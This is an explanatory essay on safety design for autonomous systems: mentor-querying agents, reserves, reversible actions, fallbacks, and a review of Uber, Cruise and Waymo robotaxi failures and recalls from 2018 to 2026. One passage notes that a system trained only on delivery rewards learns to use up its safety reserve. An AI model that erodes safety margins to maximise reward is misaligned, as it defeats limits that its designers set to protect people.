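If an agent asks its mentor for help less and less often, in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. In the proof, the possible situations are divided into many sections and the right action in each is chosen independently, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess in them.

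The positive result needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a family simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. What is safe in one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar ones, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation:

$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \leq K\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Here $m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation *x*, and μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The constant *K* limits how quickly advice from *x'* becomes unreliable as the two situations grow further apart. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but it asks for help if the mentor has never advised the algorithm's chosen action in a similar enough situation. As runs get longer, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approaches zero, and so does the gap between its survival chance and the mentor's.

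The 2024 paper ended by asking whether an agent could also earn high rewards when its own actions determine which situations it meets next. The 2025 paper proves that it can, under similar assumptions. The catch is the number of questions. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the number of questions in *T* steps grows roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

Ignoring constants, an agent making a million decisions would ask roughly 100,000 questions if *n* is 2, 530,000 if *n* is 10, and 930,000 if *n* is 100. Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as barely sublinear and suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce it considerably.

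The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly, which the paper compares to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and no such detector exists. The model also assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. But if a remote operator takes ten seconds to reply, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in that time.

### Rules that need no list

Engineers also use simple precautions that can help with many different problems. A delivery car that always keeps 20% of its battery unused can cope with a closed bridge, a cold night or a two-hour queue, and nobody has to predict which will happen. Engineers do have to know that cars can run short of energy, and spare charge does not help a car whose camera is covered in mud. The reserve must also be available when several cars need it at once. One spare tow truck is enough for a single breakdown but not for 50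 on a snowy night.

Keeping a reserve reduces how much a system can do each day. If a full battery allows ten deliveries, holding back a fifth of it leaves enough for eight. A system rewarded only for deliveries during training will learn to use up the reserve, as with the spare fuel in Lehman and colleagues' aircraft example. The designers therefore have to set the reserve as a fixed limit.

Another general precaution is to prefer reversible actions. Suppose the water in the dip is equally likely to be shallow or deep, and crossing is worth 10 if it is shallow and −100 if it is deep. Crossing is then worth −45 on average, and stopping is worth 0. If the car can creep to the edge and measure the depth for a penalty of 1, it can cross only when the water is shallow, which is worth 4 on average. This works because the designers know that the car can back away from the edge and that the depth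 will be visible from there. If the road behind is flooding too, creeping forward is harder to reverse than it appears.

Software agents face the same choice when they can archive a file instead of deleting it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a chatbot's mistake is usually wrong information, while an agent with access to tools can delete records, send messages or transfer money. An irreversible early action also limits later corrections. If each of 20 steps has an independent 2% chance of introducing a false assumption, the chance of at least one is 33%. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cascading failure" when later steps build on such errors.

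Choosing reversible actions takes time and storage and can mean missing opportunities. The agent also has to predict what can be undone. It can restore an archived file, but a colleague may have made a decision in the meantime because the file was missing.

Limiting a car's speed shortens its braking distance, which grows with the square of speed. A car that needs 14 metres to brake from 50 km/h needs about 5 metres from 30 km/h. This helps whether the obstacle in the lane is a house, a fallen tree or anything else. It does not help when the danger comes from staying somewhere too long. A car that has to travel 15 metres to clear a railway crossing is on it for 1.8 seconds at 30 km/h and 5.4 seconds at 10 km/h. Limiting speed also makes normal trips longer, so 10 kilometres takes 20 minutes at 30 km/h instead of 12 at 50 km/h.

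Operators can also limit exposure, such as by starting with ten cars instead of 1,000 or capping how much money a software agent can spend. This limits the damage if the designers know how it would occur, but a spending cap does not stop an agent from emailing confidential files to the wrong person. A small fleet also gathers evidence slowly, since ten cars need 100 times as long as 1,000 to cover the same distance.

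### When the safe default is dangerous

Many systems have a fallback, an action they take when they can't continue normally. For a driverless car this is usually to stop, and engineers call the result a "minimal risk condition". Despite the name, whether stopping is less risky than continuing depends on where the car stops. Dent and colleagues make a similar point about organisations, where doing nothing in response to new information is a decision to keep to the present course.

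| Fallback | When it can be dangerous | What the car needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | On a railway crossing, in fast traffic, or in front of a fire engine | What is behind it and what it is blocking |
| Pull over | On soft ground, or across a cycle lane or hospital entrance | Whether the space is firm and clear |
| Wait for conditions to improve | In rising water or near a spreading fire | Whether the danger is growing |
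| Hand over to a person in the car | When the person is asleep, or has two seconds to understand the scene | Whether the person is ready |
| Ask a remote operator | When the signal fails or many cars ask at once | How long an answer will take |

Remote help can fail because cars often need it at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help every two hours. About eight operators are busy on average, so 20 should normally be enough. But if a power cut puts out the traffic lights and 300 cars need help at once, the last ones wait about 14 minutes, possibly blocking junctions. A blackout in San Francisco caused this kind of trouble for Waymo's robotaxis.

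The high rate of false alarms is another reason not to stop for every alarm. At 180 false alarms an hour, a car that stopped for ten seconds after each one would spend half its time standing still. Matching the response to the possible harm makes more sense. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) sets out eight responses for software agents, ranging from carrying on with monitoring, through slowing down, gathering more information or notifying a person, to interrupting the task, switching to a fail-safe mode or calling for emergency help. Its design can also switch to a cautious mode without an alarm from the detector if a separate index is high.

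With a graded scale of responses, a car doesn't have to treat every oddity as an emergency, but designers still have to decide which responses are safest. Stopping in a dip in the road is cautious if the water ahead is deep, but reckless if a fire engine is close behind. A car therefore needs several fallbacks and a way to check which ones are available.

The system also has to check early enough. Once a car is stuck on a railway crossing behind a queue, both stopping and going may be bad. Human drivers learn not to enter a crossing until there is room to leave it on the far side. That rule works whatever stopped the queue, but someone had to know about the danger from trains to make it.

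## Robotaxi failures from 2018 to 2026

Car makers have standards for finding hazards before a vehicle goes on the road, and the public record of robotaxi failures gives some evidence of which hazards they missed.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers harm that vehicles cause when nothing in them has broken. It applies, for example, if the camera works but the software fails to recognise a pedestrian in a costume. A different standard covers faults such as a cracked camera. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle behaves safely in them.

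| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops at an ordinary red light | Engineers have found that the car brakes late on wet leaves |
| Unknown | The car correctly ignores a statue that nobody tested | The car has a dangerous reaction that nobody has discovered |

Engineers use analysis and testing to identify unknown scenarios, then make the unsafe ones safe by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle drives. They aim to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, since nobody can show that they have found every unsafe scenario.

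A scenario can count as unknown because nobody imagined it, or because nobody noticed that the car handles it badly. These problems need different remedies, so it helps to ask of each failure whether the situation was

- unlisted, meaning the software had no entry for it,
- listed but rare, or
- recognised and mishandled, meaning the car detected what mattered and responded badly.

Public documents seldom show what was on the software's list, so some of the answers below are inferences.

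UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, calls for developers to produce a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Koopman led the drafting of the standard, which includes long lists of hazards and design problems for developers to consider. It also calls for developers to keep checking their claims once the vehicle is in use. If a developer claims that its cars stay stopped for school buses, a car that passes a stopped school bus is evidence against the claim, even if nobody is hurt. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate, so an assessor must judge whether the argument is good enough.

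### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

The software switched several times between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". After each switch, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not recognise that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

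The situation was therefore not on the list, although any driver could have named it. More recordings of the same kind would not have solved the problem unless engineers had also changed how the software predicted pedestrians' movements.

When Uber's software detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. This delay made the crash worse because the car, moving at about 40 miles per hour, travelled 18 metres in that second. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to act in the meantime, but she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

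### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for a report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel prepared for Cruise. Exponent found that the software detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, so the car left the traffic lane instead of staying still. A side camera showed the woman's legs, but the software did not track them.

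This case doesn't fit a single category. The software had an entry for collisions and a fallback for them, but it didn't recognise that a person was under the car, which made it dangerous to pull over. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. A rule that the car must stay still after any impact until somebody has checked would also have protected her, even if the software couldn't identify what had happened.

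In its recall of 950 vehicles, Cruise estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance is between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could not have relied on road testing to reveal the problem.

### Waymo's recalls

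Waymo runs the largest American robotaxi fleet, and its failures are the best documented. A recall of its cars usually means a software update or a restriction on where they drive. The vehicle counts below are the number of cars each recall covered, not the number that failed.

| Failure | Vehicles recalled | Incidents | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations, September–November 2025 | Recurred |
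| Driving into flood water | 3,791 | 1, April 2026 | Interim restrictions; final remedy pending when Waymo filed the recall |
| Entering closed freeway lanes, first recall | 3,871 | 13, April–May 2026 | Recurred |
| Entering closed freeway lanes, second recall | 4,488 | 11, October–November 2026 | No final remedy by 30 November |
| Losing an officer's signal | 4,488 | 1 collision, May 2026 | Update completed on 6 November |

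**School buses.** American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on too soon. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes the error to software that Waymo released in August 2025 with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and the new software could wrongly classify a waiting car as being in the bus's way, causing the car to move off.

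The car had recognised the bus but mishandled it because two sensible rules conflicted. Earlier versions also had the rule about priority vehicles, but it had not caused this behaviour. Miles driven before the update were therefore poor evidence of how the cars would behave after it.

Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March 2026.

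At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB reports that the worker wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Even a fully effective software fix for the conflict over priority vehicles might not have prevented this.

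**Flooded roads.** On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered a flooded section of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The car had again detected a hazard but mishandled it. The filing does not explain why the car continued. The software may have underestimated the depth, or it may have treated stopping on a fast road as more dangerous.

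Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This doesn't require the cars to judge water depth, but it works only if Waymo can predict where floods will happen.

**Closed freeway lanes.** Waymo tried several remedies in 2026, but its cars kept entering closed freeway lanes. The first two rows below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later counts come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), and the restriction of 6 November comes from Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

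| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume on 25 June |
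| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | Changed its operating limits on 6 November to reduce exposure to closures |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered coned-off roadworks | Added restrictions, then suspended freeway service nationwide |

Waymo said that in the May incidents its cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second mistake is a bad response to something the car recognised, rather than a failure of recognition. The filing doesn't include the number of cars that made each mistake.

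A person would see both a closed ramp and a line of cones as signs of a closed road. If the software treats them as separate kinds of hazard, a fix for one may do nothing for the other, which is the difficulty in Koopman's heavy-tail argument. Another possibility is that the June update addressed the right problem but did not work well enough. The public accounts don't show which explanation is right.

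The failures were also clustered, with at least 15 of the 24 incidents falling on three days. Cars running the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure, so a fleet may go months without trouble and then fail several times in one night.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the order came after three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November and, the next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problems.

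In May 2026, a police officer directing traffic at a junction stopped a Waymo car with a hand signal. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo found that the software had not adequately retained the instruction while the officer was out of sight, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

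The car recognised the signal correctly but treated the instruction as over once the person giving it was out of view. Uber's software had a related fault in 2018, when it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. Both systems collected the information they needed and then stopped using it. A detector that judges each camera image separately would probably miss this kind of error, because a clear junction looks ordinary.

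### Why the blackout overwhelmed remote staff

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But city officials, using Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

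These figures are compatible because a crossing counts as successful even if the car waits half an hour first. At some dark signals, the cars sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. They wait until somebody answers, according to a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Early in the blackout, most cars drove on. As the blackout continued into the evening, the cars sent more requests, and a backlog formed.

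An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes two minutes. They need about

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 1 \times 2}{60} \approx 33$$

operators. If each car asks ten times an hour, they need

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 10 \times 2}{60} \approx 333.$$

A company with 50 operators would have plenty on a normal day. If requests are independent, the number of busy operators usually stays within about 12 of the average. During a blackout, the requests have a common cause, so many arrive at once.

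With 50 operators, the company can answer 25 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars are requesting help, each car gets an answer about every 40 minutes. In that time, it drives for six minutes, waits for 32 and receives help for two. If every answer lets a car cross one dark signal, the fleet still makes 1,500 crossings an hour. The fleet would pass 7,000 crossings in less than five hours, even though the average car would spend 80% of its time waiting.

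Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., according to the filing with the CPUC.

Waymo's hotline for emergency services, the cars' other source of human help, was also slow. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff waited 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in remote requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports. A hotline is much less useful as a fallback if the same event overloads both it and the remote staff.

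Dark signals were on the software's list, and the cars often handled them, but Waymo had not planned for so many requests at once. A city-wide outage is therefore best described as listed but rare. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he adds that sorting and assigning requests poorly could make delays even longer than the staff shortage would suggest. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have needed to free particular cars first.

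Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark traffic signals more decisively. That should reduce requests to remote staff in another blackout. An earthquake could also damage roads and cut the wireless links to those staff. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

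### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

The failures are only part of Waymo's safety record. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats. A peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) gives more detail on how Waymo makes such comparisons, using 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers compared the crashes that Waymo had to report to NHTSA with human crash rates per mile in the same areas.

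The study found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare. For pedestrians, crashes causing any injury were 92% less common.

Waymo employees wrote the study. They had to estimate how many human crashes were missing from the records, because people don't report every minor crash to the police. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi is safer than a careful driver. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo later had trouble with closed lanes. The study can't show how robotaxis compare with human drivers on deaths, because even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 275 million miles to show that it matched them.

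A 2024 study compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with the number expected from human drivers. There were nine claims for property damage, compared with 78 expected, and two for injury, compared with 26 expected. A claim depends partly on who was responsible, so this method is less likely to count a crash against a robotaxi when somebody else ran into it. But Waymo employees again helped write the study, along with researchers from the insurer Swiss Re.

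The Los Angeles Times also looked at the federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). It reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

These comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets. But they count only crashes, so they provide little information about most of the failures in the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault in its 2025 recall or from the 11 most recent closed-lane incidents, so those incidents don't affect the comparisons.

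Eleven incidents without a collision are also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the incidents were independent and each had the same chance of a collision, that chance could still be as high as about 24%, at 95% confidence. Clustering weakens the evidence further, because three cars entering the same empty lane on one night provide little more information than one car.

A robotaxi could be safer than human drivers on average but worse around school buses. To find out, researchers would need the number of illegal passes per stopped bus for robotaxis and for human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't give them. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus in Austin on 12 January.

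### Whether anyone could have named the hazards

All of these hazards are familiar. People cross roads away from crosswalks, traffic lights lose power, and driving manuals tell learners how to handle school buses, floods, cones and police officers. Smith writes that before the blackout, he and a colleague had called for planning that allowed for overwhelmed remote assistants, and that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for emergencies.

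This supports the hypothesis that most serious robotaxi hazards can be named in advance. If the hypothesis is right, engineers would gain more from checking how cars respond to familiar hazards than from trying to imagine bizarre ones. In most of the Waymo cases, the hazard was already on the list and something else went wrong, such as which of two rules took priority or the number of staff.

One objection is that the names are too broad, since after a failure it is easy to choose a description that makes it look obvious. Engineers could easily list "school bus", but it was much harder to list "the car stops for a school bus, then drives on because its software calculates that it is in the bus's way", which resulted from an interaction between a courtesy rule and new prediction software. They could also easily have listed "collision with a pedestrian" without considering that another car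 might throw a pedestrian under their car and that the software would misclassify the impact as a side collision.

However, engineers often don't need the full description. After every software update, they could have tested whether a car stays stopped for a bus, without predicting why it might move. The objection is stronger for Cruise, where reproducing the fault in a test would have required an unusual sequence of events.

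A more serious problem is that failures may not become public if bystanders don't recognise them. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation (PE25013) after a media report of one incident, according to its letter to Waymo. Bystanders can recognise when a car breaks a well-known rule, and the police can issue a citation for it. But if a robotaxi drives over a fire hose, bystanders may not connect it with the loss of water at the fire.

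Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all failures involve hazards that people could easily have named, and that half of those failures become public, compared with 5% of the others. Out of 100 failures, the public would hear about 25 of the first kind and 2.5 of the second, so about 91% of reported failures would be of the first kind. The chance that all seven cases above would be of that kind is then about 51%, even though the true share is only half.

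News coverage could also overrepresent strange failures, because journalists like strange stories. A robotaxi that failed to handle a house on a lorry would probably get more attention than one that stopped too long at a junction. The direction of the selection bias depends on whether anybody notices the strange failures.

Companies and regulators also decide what information to release. Cruise's first public statements left out the dragging, and the California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits partly on the grounds that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked the total number of school-bus incidents confidential. In January 2026, Waymo told the state commission only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances"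 during the blackout, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

The public record therefore shows that naming a hazard is not enough to make a car handle it safely, but it can't show what share of all failures involve hazards that somebody could have named. A regulator could estimate that share better by randomly sampling driving logs and having independent reviewers compare each failure with the hazard list the company wrote before the drive. The reviewers would still miss some harm outside the sensors' range, such as the loss of water at the fire.
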